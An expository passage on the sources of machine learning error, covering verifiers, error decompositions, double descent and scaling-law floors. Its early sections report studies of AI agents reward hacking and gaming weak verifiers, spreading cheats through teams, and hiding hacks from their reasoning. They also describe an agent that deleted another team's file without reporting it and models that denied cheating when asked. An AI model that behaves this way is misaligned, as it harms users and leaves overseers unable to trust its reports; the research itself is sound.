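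A verifier's error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how training will go. Arunkumar and colleagues cite one study that found training could tolerate noisy verifiers with error rates up to double digits. In another, systematic errors had effects ranging from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict the outcome. As with wrong labels, random errors partly cancel out, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. The damage is worst when the verifier overrates something the model can easily do more of, such as citing extra features.

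Verification is harder for open-ended questions, where developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, in one version and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in the other. Three leading models from different companies, none of them involved in training, served as reference judges. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

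At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three judges rejected:

| Subject | Weak verifier, start to end | Strong verifier, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the weak verifier, a growing share of new rewards went to criteria that the answers did not meet. The strong verifier made fewer of these mistakes, and their share did not grow. Both verifiers gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end.

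Even the strong verifier could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those who compared the answers without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A longer answer has more chances to mention something in the rubric, and a false statement doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it.

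Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They measured how much the model's probabilities for its answers changed when it was given the rubric. In all four main runs, this change was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the judges' scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop. This doesn't conflict with the proof by Moya and colleagues, because a signal can work in four runs without working in general.

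### Cheating by current models

Researchers outside an AI company can rarely watch its training, so they test the finished models for cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the high end with 62.8%, while OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

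Gray Swan's test also counts behaviour other than fooling a scoring program. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent tasked with freeing space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates don't show how much of this behaviour came from errors accepted in training. But they vary so widely between models that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of current training methods.

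How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on their instructions and on what they see their teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Cheating spread even when it was caught, with 34% of agents cheating after they saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may therefore cheat more often in a team.

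Cheating is also difficult to count. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that tests usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits them. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes but not for others an agent may find. Asking the model doesn't work well either. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

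Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes mention there that they are taking a shortcut. Training that acts directly on the reasoning can hide shortcuts without preventing them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of such training, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

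## Where the remaining error comes from

Accurate labels and an exact verifier would fix the problems of a bad proxy, but trained models would still make mistakes. The inputs may not contain enough information, the model may be too simple, the training examples may be too few, or training may stop too early. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error above the best possible level into three parts. Adding the best possible level itself gives

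$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Here R is the risk, the expected loss on new cases. The function f* is the best possible function of the inputs, and f_F is the best function in the family F that the model can represent. The function f_n is the member of F with the lowest training loss, and f̂ is the model that training produces. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any loss.

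| Part of the error | What reduces it | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | More informative inputs | More measurements, and more data to learn from them |
| Approximation | A larger or better-suited family of models | More estimation error and computation |
| Estimation | More training examples | Data and computation |
| Optimisation | Longer or better training | Computation |

### Error that the inputs leave open

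Suppose 10% of patients with identical readings have a certain illness. Calling them all healthy is wrong for 10%, and calling them all ill is wrong for 90%. Guessing at random gives an error rate in between. No predictor that sees only these readings can have an error rate below 10% on these patients.

Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate the Bayes error. If η(x) is the probability that a patient with readings x is ill, the Bayes error is

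$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

The same patients now take a second test, which is positive for a tenth of them, 82% of whom are ill, and negative for the rest, 2% of whom are ill. The best predictor follows its result, with an error rate of 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.036, or 3.6%. Just as many patients are ill as before, so error is "irreducible" only for a given set of inputs.

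The second test reduces the lowest possible error rate on average, but raises it from 10% to 18% for patients who test positive. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, gives a similar example about selling property. A sale may look almost impossible until the model learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the probability of a sale closer to one half.

Extra inputs make the model harder to fit. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a new input can completely separate two overlapping classes, but the model then needs more data. Some of the irreducible error becomes estimation error, which more examples can reduce.

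Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, so researchers sometimes estimate the floor from how often people disagree about a label. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, report that this estimate was too high for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. About 50 people had labelled each test image, and their disagreement implied a floor above the 0.05% error rate of an existing network. The researchers attribute this to the labellers having seen the photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the original labels in effect described the full-size pictures.

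### A model that is too simple or has seen too little

Suppose we plot patients by two blood readings, and they spread evenly over a disc. Everyone inside an inner circle with half the disc's area is healthy, and everyone outside it is ill. The readings determine the illness exactly, so the irreducible error is zero. But a model that can only separate patients with a straight line will misclassify at least about 39% of them. It does best by cutting a slice off one side of the disc and classifying the patients in it as ill. The remaining error is approximation error, and more training examples would not reduce it.

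Letting the model also use the squared distance from the centre, scaled to run from 0 to 1, does help. A patient is ill exactly when this number is above 0.5, so a single threshold is enough. Unlike the second test, the squared distance adds no information about the patient, since it can be calculated from the two readings, but it allows the model to represent the right rule.

The model still has to estimate the threshold from a sample. If the highest value among the healthy patients is 0.44 and the lowest among the ill is 0.60, any threshold between them fits the sample perfectly. The midpoint, 0.52, misclassifies 2% of new patients, and all of this error is estimation error. Over many random samples of n patients, the midpoint's average error is almost exactly 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 4.5% for 10 patients, 0.5% for 100 and 0.05% for 1,000.

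Learning is fast here because one threshold classifies every patient correctly. According to Bottou and Bousquet, the error above the floor usually shrinks at a rate between 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. At the slower rate, reducing that error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data.

Training until the loss can go no lower removes optimisation error, but it can waste effort because the training loss is only an estimate of the risk. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems where examples are scarce from those where computing time is scarce. When time is scarce, rough optimisation on more examples can give a lower total error. In their analysis of linear models with convex losses, stochastic gradient descent was among the worst methods at minimising the training loss, but among the fastest at reaching a low error on new cases. Optimisation error can be negative,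 because a model whose training stops early may do better on new cases than the one with the lowest training loss.

### Bias and variance

Another way to divide up the error is to imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples. For squared error, the expected loss is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - y^*)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y^* - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

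where y* is the true average outcome for a given input and f̄ is the average prediction over all the training samples. (Many textbooks call the middle term squared bias.)

Suppose patients with certain readings recover in 9 days on average, with a variance of 1. Models trained on three different samples predict 6, 8 and 10 days. Their average is 8, so the squared bias is (9 − 8)² = 1. The variance of the predictions is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Adding the noise of 1 gives a total error of 4.67. Using the average of the three predictions would remove the variance and leave an error of 2.

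The noise is the irreducible error, and it is tempting to equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that this is wrong in general. Estimation error has two parts: a systematic part, which they call estimation bias, and a part that varies with the sample, which they call estimation variance. For squared error and a broad family of related losses,

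$$\text{bias} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation bias}$$

$$\text{variance} = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation variance}$$

where the errors are averages over training samples. The two ways of dividing the error coincide for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line.

Estimation bias can be negative, because an average of models may fit better than any single model of the same kind. For example, if each model predicts one value below a cut-off and another above it, the average of two models with different cut-offs has three levels, which neither model can produce alone. In an experiment with decision trees, Brown and Ali found that the bias fell to zero while the approximation error stayed above zero. A low bias therefore does not prove that a model can represent the right rule.

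Larger models tend to have less bias but more variance, so the traditional advice was to choose a medium-sized one. However, *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that both bias and variance can fall as a neural network gets wider.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also applies the idea to a single trained model, measuring how much of its total error comes from variance across repeated attempts at the same task. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, that share is zero. A more capable model can make fewer errors overall and still have a higher share.

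### No free lunch

Every learning algorithm favours some rules over others when several fit the training data. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no preference is best for every conceivable problem. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, all algorithms have the same accuracy on unseen cases when that accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling those cases.

Suppose a model predicts whether each of two unseen patients is ill or healthy. There are four possible labellings of the patients. Whatever the model predicts, it is right about both patients under one labelling, right about one patient under two, and wrong about both under the other. Averaged over the four labellings, it is right half the time, regardless of its training data. A second version of the theorem, which doesn't use an average, states that for every algorithm there is some task on which it probably does badly, although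 another algorithm does it perfectly.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that these theorems do not show that each real problem needs its own specially designed algorithm, although people often cite them as evidence for this. Almost all of the labellings in Wolpert's average are patternless. A string of bits has a pattern if some program shorter than the string can print it, and fewer than two strings in a million have a program at least 20 bits shorter. Real labels are far more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised well even though these images had no meaningful spatial structure.

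The theorems therefore rule out an algorithm that works without any assumptions, but they don't set a minimum error for medical diagnosis or programming. How well an algorithm does on those tasks depends on whether its assumptions match the patterns in the data.

### Perfect on the training data

The threshold model fits its sample perfectly and still misclassifies some new patients. Large neural networks can fit training data perfectly even when the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It reached 100% accuracy on them and about 86% on test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the network again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing among ten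 classes would give. It had memorised the random labels, and training did not take much longer than with the true ones.

A model that fits its training data perfectly can't get below the irreducible error either. Suppose the medical model also received each patient's record number. It could memorise who was ill and make no mistakes in training, but record numbers don't help predict illness in new patients, so it would still be wrong about at least 3.6% of them. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the general result that, if the irreducible error rate is q, any model that fits perfectly has a gap of at least q between its training error and its true error, however much data it has.

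It is harder to explain why the network with true labels did so well, because statistics textbooks had long warned that a model with zero training error would usually generalise poorly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of fitting noisy data perfectly: benign, where predictions are right almost everywhere; tempered, where they are roughly right but clearly less accurate because of the noise; and catastrophic, where they are wrong everywhere. A model that gives each new case the label of the nearest training case is tempered, because it copies the wrong labels along with the right ones.

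As a model grows, its test error may fall, rise to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named this pattern double descent, though researchers had observed it decades earlier.

A small calculation shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose that a model with one weight has to fit a random error of 1 in a training case whose input is 0.1. The weight must be 10, which adds 10 to the prediction for a new case with an input of 1. If the model also has a second input, which is 1 in the training case, many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. That pair adds only 1.09 to the prediction for a new case with both inputs equal to 1. A model that can barely fit the noise may need extreme weights to do it,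 while a larger model can fit it with smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models, stochastic gradient descent tends to find these small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones.

The explanation is less complete for deep networks. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Near the peak in test loss, a single network had an average loss of 8.66, compared with 2.30 for giving all ten classes equal probability. When they averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled by adding noise during training, the loss was 2.30. This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one particular network that happens to fit the data, but they still describe double descent as not well understood in full generality.

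Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees that there is much of a mystery. Wilson reproduces both benign overfitting and double descent with simple linear models, and argues that large networks generalise because they can represent almost anything but favour simple solutions. An older theorem supports this. If a program of K bits can describe a model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

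$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A model that fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes has a true error below about 24%, with 95% confidence. Wilson cites a calculation of this type that put the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%.

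Sterkenburg and colleagues object to using simplicity as the explanation. A description's length depends on its language, so a model that is simple in one language can be complicated in another. The formula works for any language fixed before seeing the data, including one in which only strange rules are short. It can therefore guarantee that a particular compressed model generalises, but it doesn't explain why networks can find models of real photographs that compress so well. Explaining that still requires an assumption about the world, much as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest.

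Double descent may matter less in practice than the attention it has received suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally doesn't appear when researchers increase the size of language models, possibly because common precautions such as stopping training early suppress it. Language models also usually don't come close to fitting their pretraining data perfectly. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the same words can continue in many ways.

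### When new cases come from a different source

The decomposition assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. If the training cases come from a source P and the cases in use come from a source Q, the error in use is

$$R_Q(\hat f) = R_P(\hat f) + \big[R_Q(\hat f) - R_P(\hat f)\big]$$

The four parts add up to only the first term. The bracketed term is the effect of distribution shift, and it can be large even when the first term is zero.

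Suppose the clinic's supplier changes a chemical in the second test. The test still detects 82% of ill patients, but it is now positive for half of the healthy ones instead of 2%. A model that still follows the test is wrong for 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 46.8% of patients, while one that ignored it would be wrong for 10%. More data from before the change wouldn't help, because those data support the old rule.

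Shift can also do harm even when the error rate falls. Suppose the original test is used to screen the general population, where only 1% of people are ill. Its result is now wrong for 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.18 = 2.2% of people, which is lower than the clinic's 3.6%. But calling everyone healthy would be wrong for only 1%, so the test now makes more than twice as many mistakes as a rule that uses no information about the person.

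Held-out test data from the old source can't reveal either problem, or the shortcuts described earlier. Teacher forcing exposes language models to a mild shift. Developers have to notice the change before they can collect examples from the new source and train again. The decomposition then applies to that source.

### When error does reach zero

Some learning problems have no remaining error, and this has been proved for the perceptron. The perceptron predicts a label of +1 or −1 for an input x from the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights that starts at zero. It changes w only after a mistake, by adding yx, where y is the correct label.

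Suppose that some direction u, of length 1, separates the two classes with a margin ρ, meaning that y(u·x) is at least ρ in every case, and that no input is longer than r. Each mistake then increases u·w by at least ρ. Each mistake also increases the squared length of w by at most r², because w·x had the wrong sign. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mρ and the length of w is at most r√M. Since u·w can't be greater than the length of w,

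$$M\rho \le r\sqrt{M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \frac{r^2}{\rho^2}$$

*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits this result to Albert Novikoff in 1962. With r = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many cases it sees. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this limit also doesn't depend on the number of inputs per case.

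If every case the perceptron is ever given satisfies these conditions, it eventually stops making mistakes, but it is hard to know when it has made its last one. A perceptron that fits a finite training set perfectly may still be wrong about new cases. A bound in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) implies that, with the same radius and margin and a million training examples, its true error is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The bound shrinks as the number of examples grows but never reaches zero.

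When a task has few possible inputs, researchers can test a model on all of them. The network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to detect symmetry had only 64 possible inputs, so a test on all 64 leaves no other input on which it could fail.

A program can sometimes learn a rule exactly even when there are far too many cases to check. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of switches in some hidden subset of 100 switches are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and any two of them predict different results for half of all switch settings. Each random example therefore has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong subset. After 120 examples, the probability that any wrong subset is left is less than one in a million. A program that finds the remaining subset by solving equations will predict the light correctly for all 2¹⁰⁰ settings, almost none of which it has seen.

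Models are usually trained for good average performance, which allows mistakes on rare inputs. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that AI research should instead aim for correctness on every input, at least for deductive reasoning.

In each of these examples, the inputs determine the answer, the model can represent the right rule, and the algorithm can find that rule from the available cases. The rule must also stay the same for the model to remain correct. If someone rewires the light, a program that was right about every setting can be wrong about half of them.

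## How error falls with scale, and whether it has a floor

Developers can forecast a large language model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. The formulas for this are called scaling laws. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

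$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit.

The terms roughly match the parts of the error that Bottou and Bousquet distinguish. E is the irreducible error. The second term is approximation error, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters does worse than the best possible predictor. The third combines estimation and optimisation error, because training takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

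### Ten times the parameters and ten times the data

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the law. It estimated the floor E at 1.8172, with α = 0.3478 and A = 482.01 for the size term, and β = 0.3658 and B = 2085.43 for the data term.

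For Chinchilla and some larger models, this gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.082 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 0 | 1.817 |

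Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much computation. This lowers the loss by only 0.088, or 4.4%. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and it would be 16.2% if the loss reached its floor.

The fall looks small because E makes up most of the loss. The part above E drops by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. But the next hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than 0.04.

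### Why the original fit was wrong

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's size from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour. They set aside five outliers and found that the original constants fitted the remaining 240 runs badly.

There were two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which, with its settings, made it stop before reaching the best fit. The original team confirmed the second mistake. This mistake also explains why their confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

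The correction changed the recommended ratio of training data to model size. The original formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their two other methods. The refitted formula also gives about 20.

The correction also raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82. With the original constants, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data would have a predicted loss of 1.806, below the corrected floor.

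### Whether E is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is to someone who knows the true probabilities. If the next token is w with probability p(w), the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

A model's expected loss is always the average entropy of the next word given its context, plus a penalty for giving the wrong probabilities. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, and no predictor can have a lower expected loss. So some floor exists, though it could be close to zero. It is harder to establish whether the constant E in a fitted scaling law measures that floor.

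E is not one fixed number for all English, because entropy depends on the kind of text and on how much of the preceding text the predictor sees. In the 1950s Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and interpreted the results as showing that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise with four language models. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. They also found, by direct counting rather than with a model, slight correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. Poetry was harder to predict and its loss did seem to level off, although this could reflect what the models had trained on.

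The estimated floor also depends on which formula is used. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code for *Scaling Laws for Code*. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gave a floor of 0.219. A more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra data depends on the model's size, gave a floor of zero. Farseer fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. It also predicted the results of three larger runs to within about 1%, while the other formula's predictions were 1.7% to 3.5% too high.

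This is good evidence that Farseer forecasts the loss of code models better over that range, but it only weakly supports a floor of zero, because the lowest loss in the larger runs, 0.254, was still above both proposed floors. A loss of zero would also require a model to predict every token of a program with certainty, and programmers choose variable names and comments fairly freely.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, argue that only one component of the loss follows a power law, meaning that it shrinks like the size term in the formula. They group predictions by how highly the model ranked the correct token. Suppose that the correct token comes first 80% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.6, and second 20% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.2. The loss is then 0.731, which splits into three parts:

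- Error-entropy, 0.500, is the entropy of the ranks (80% and 20%). It would be zero if the correct token always had the same rank.
- Self-alignment, 0.007, measures how far the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 (0.75 and 0.25), differ from those frequencies.
- Confidence, 0.223, is −log(0.6 + 0.2), which falls as the typical probabilities rise.

Across 32 models, error-entropy fell steadily with size, while the other two parts of the loss showed no consistent trend. Yan and colleagues conclude that the loss falls more slowly in large models because error-entropy makes up less of it. Error-entropy fitted a power law better than the loss did in seven of nine comparisons within a model family, but mostly by a small margin. It can't fall to zero on unpredictable text, because if two words are equally likely to come next, the model's first choice will be wrong half the time.

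### Different floors from the same data

Researchers estimate E by extending a curve far beyond the models they have trained, and curves with very different floors can look alike within the measured range. Take two invented laws, where x is the amount of computation relative to the smallest run:

| x | 2 + x^(−0.3) | 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.176) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
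| 100 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 1.50 |

If all the runs use between 1 and 10 times the smallest run's computation, a little noise is enough to hide the difference between the two laws. But reaching a loss of 2.1 takes about 2,150 times the smallest run's computation under the first law and about 180 times under the second.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. For each set, they fitted the five-number law in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's computation, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss.

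Part of this spread came from the standard fitting method, which had not found the best constants. But better fitting doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial data set, two laws both within 1% of the best fit still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Besiroglu and colleagues give their E a standard error of 0.03, which reflects how much the best fit changes when they resample the runs. That standard error doesn't cover other formulas, or other constants that fit the same runs nearly as well.

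More recently, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated the floor for web text collected in August 2026 at 0.317 per byte (roughly per character), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The lowest loss measured for any model caps the range, since the floor can't be higher than a loss that a model has reached. The paper calls the uncertainty about the floor its most important limitation. One model in the study, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.446, of which between 25% and 42% is still removable, depending on where in the range the floor lies.

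Assuming four to five characters per token, the refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.817 per token is 0.36 to 0.45 per character, which is above the entire 2026 range. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts and tokenisers, but it is another reason to treat a fitted E as a description of one set of experiments.

### Where the exponents come from

Scaling laws began as curves that happened to fit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive one of the exponents from two properties of the text itself. The first is how fast the next token's entropy approaches its limit as the context grows to n tokens, which they take to be proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they take to be proportional to n^(−β).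 (This β is unrelated to the one in the scaling law.)

A training set of P tokens measures these correlations with random noise proportional to 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use a token n places back only if n^(−β) is larger than the noise. This limits the useful context to a length

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The loss above the floor is then proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

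More data helps because it makes weaker, more distant connections detectable. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. With these exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

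Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch, and the results matched both predictions with no constants fitted to the models' learning curves. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Their tests covered only a few tens of tokens of useful context, far less than current models use. The theory explains how fast the loss approaches the floor H∞, but not how high the floor is.

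*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a law for both model size and data under stronger assumptions, including that the patterns linking tokens across tasks have strengths that follow a power law, and that a network learns each pattern at the same rate as a much simpler statistical method. Under this law, the loss above the floor depends only on the larger of the size and data terms, so extra data hardly helps a model that has too few parameters. When the two terms are equal, their sum is twice the larger one, so the additive law, which Majumdar presents as this special case, matches the new law only if the constants change. For Chinchilla, where the terms are nearly equal, ten times the data alone would lower the loss by 0.043 under the refitted additive law, about half the gain from increasing both size and data.

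### Why a loss floor is not a floor on wrong answers

Suppose people answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", each a third of the time. No model can predict which wording a person will use, so its expected loss on the whole answer is at least ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, even though all three answers are right. Much of the entropy of text comes from this kind of free choice, where none of the options is an error.

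A model at the floor could also often be wrong, because it would reproduce misprints and popular misconceptions as frequently as they occur in its training text. E is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of wrong answers.

The loss also gives every token equal weight, while the success of an answer may depend on only a few. Suppose a single token decides whether a 200-token solution is right, and training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The success rate then rises from 10% to 90%, but the average loss per token falls by only log 9 divided by 200, or 0.011, an eighth of what Chinchilla would gain from ten times the parameters and data. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount without changing the success rate. Tasks with many steps can magnify small improvements further, because every step has to go right.

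A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain on a task, as it did with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that used the same amount of computation but had more parameters (280 billion) and fewer training tokens (300 billion). The refitted law gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, which is 1.3% lower. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. These losses are calculated from the law, and the models may have differed in other ways that affected their exam scores. Even so, a developer who saw only the fall in loss would probably not have expected so large a gain.

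### A proposed ceiling on reliability

Majumdar also proposes a limit on how reliable any model can be at a given task. It depends on how much the prompt X reveals about the desired output Y:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left afterwards, and I(X;Y) is the difference. Suppose an assistant has to book one of four hotels, each equally likely to be the one a traveller wants, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The request names a city, which leaves two hotels, so H(Y | X) is 1 bit. I(X;Y) is therefore also 1 bit, and R* is 0.5.

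Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into two parts, resolvable and subjective. If the traveller's past bookings show which hotel they want, the missing bit is resolvable, and giving the assistant those records raises R* to 1. If the answer depends on a taste that has no fixed value, the gap is subjective and no extra context closes it. A larger model closes neither gap. Majumdar classes proofs and fully specified programs as having no gap, factual questions and medical diagnosis as having only a resolvable gap, and creative writing as having a subjective one.

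The central theorem is sound. A model whose only input is the prompt can't produce an output that contains more information about Y than the prompt does. Retrieving documents or asking a clarifying question can therefore help where a larger model would not. The second medical test described earlier helped in the same way.

But a model's share of right answers can exceed R*. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy and the prompt contains no information about the patient. Then I(X;Y) and R* are both zero, yet a model that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time.

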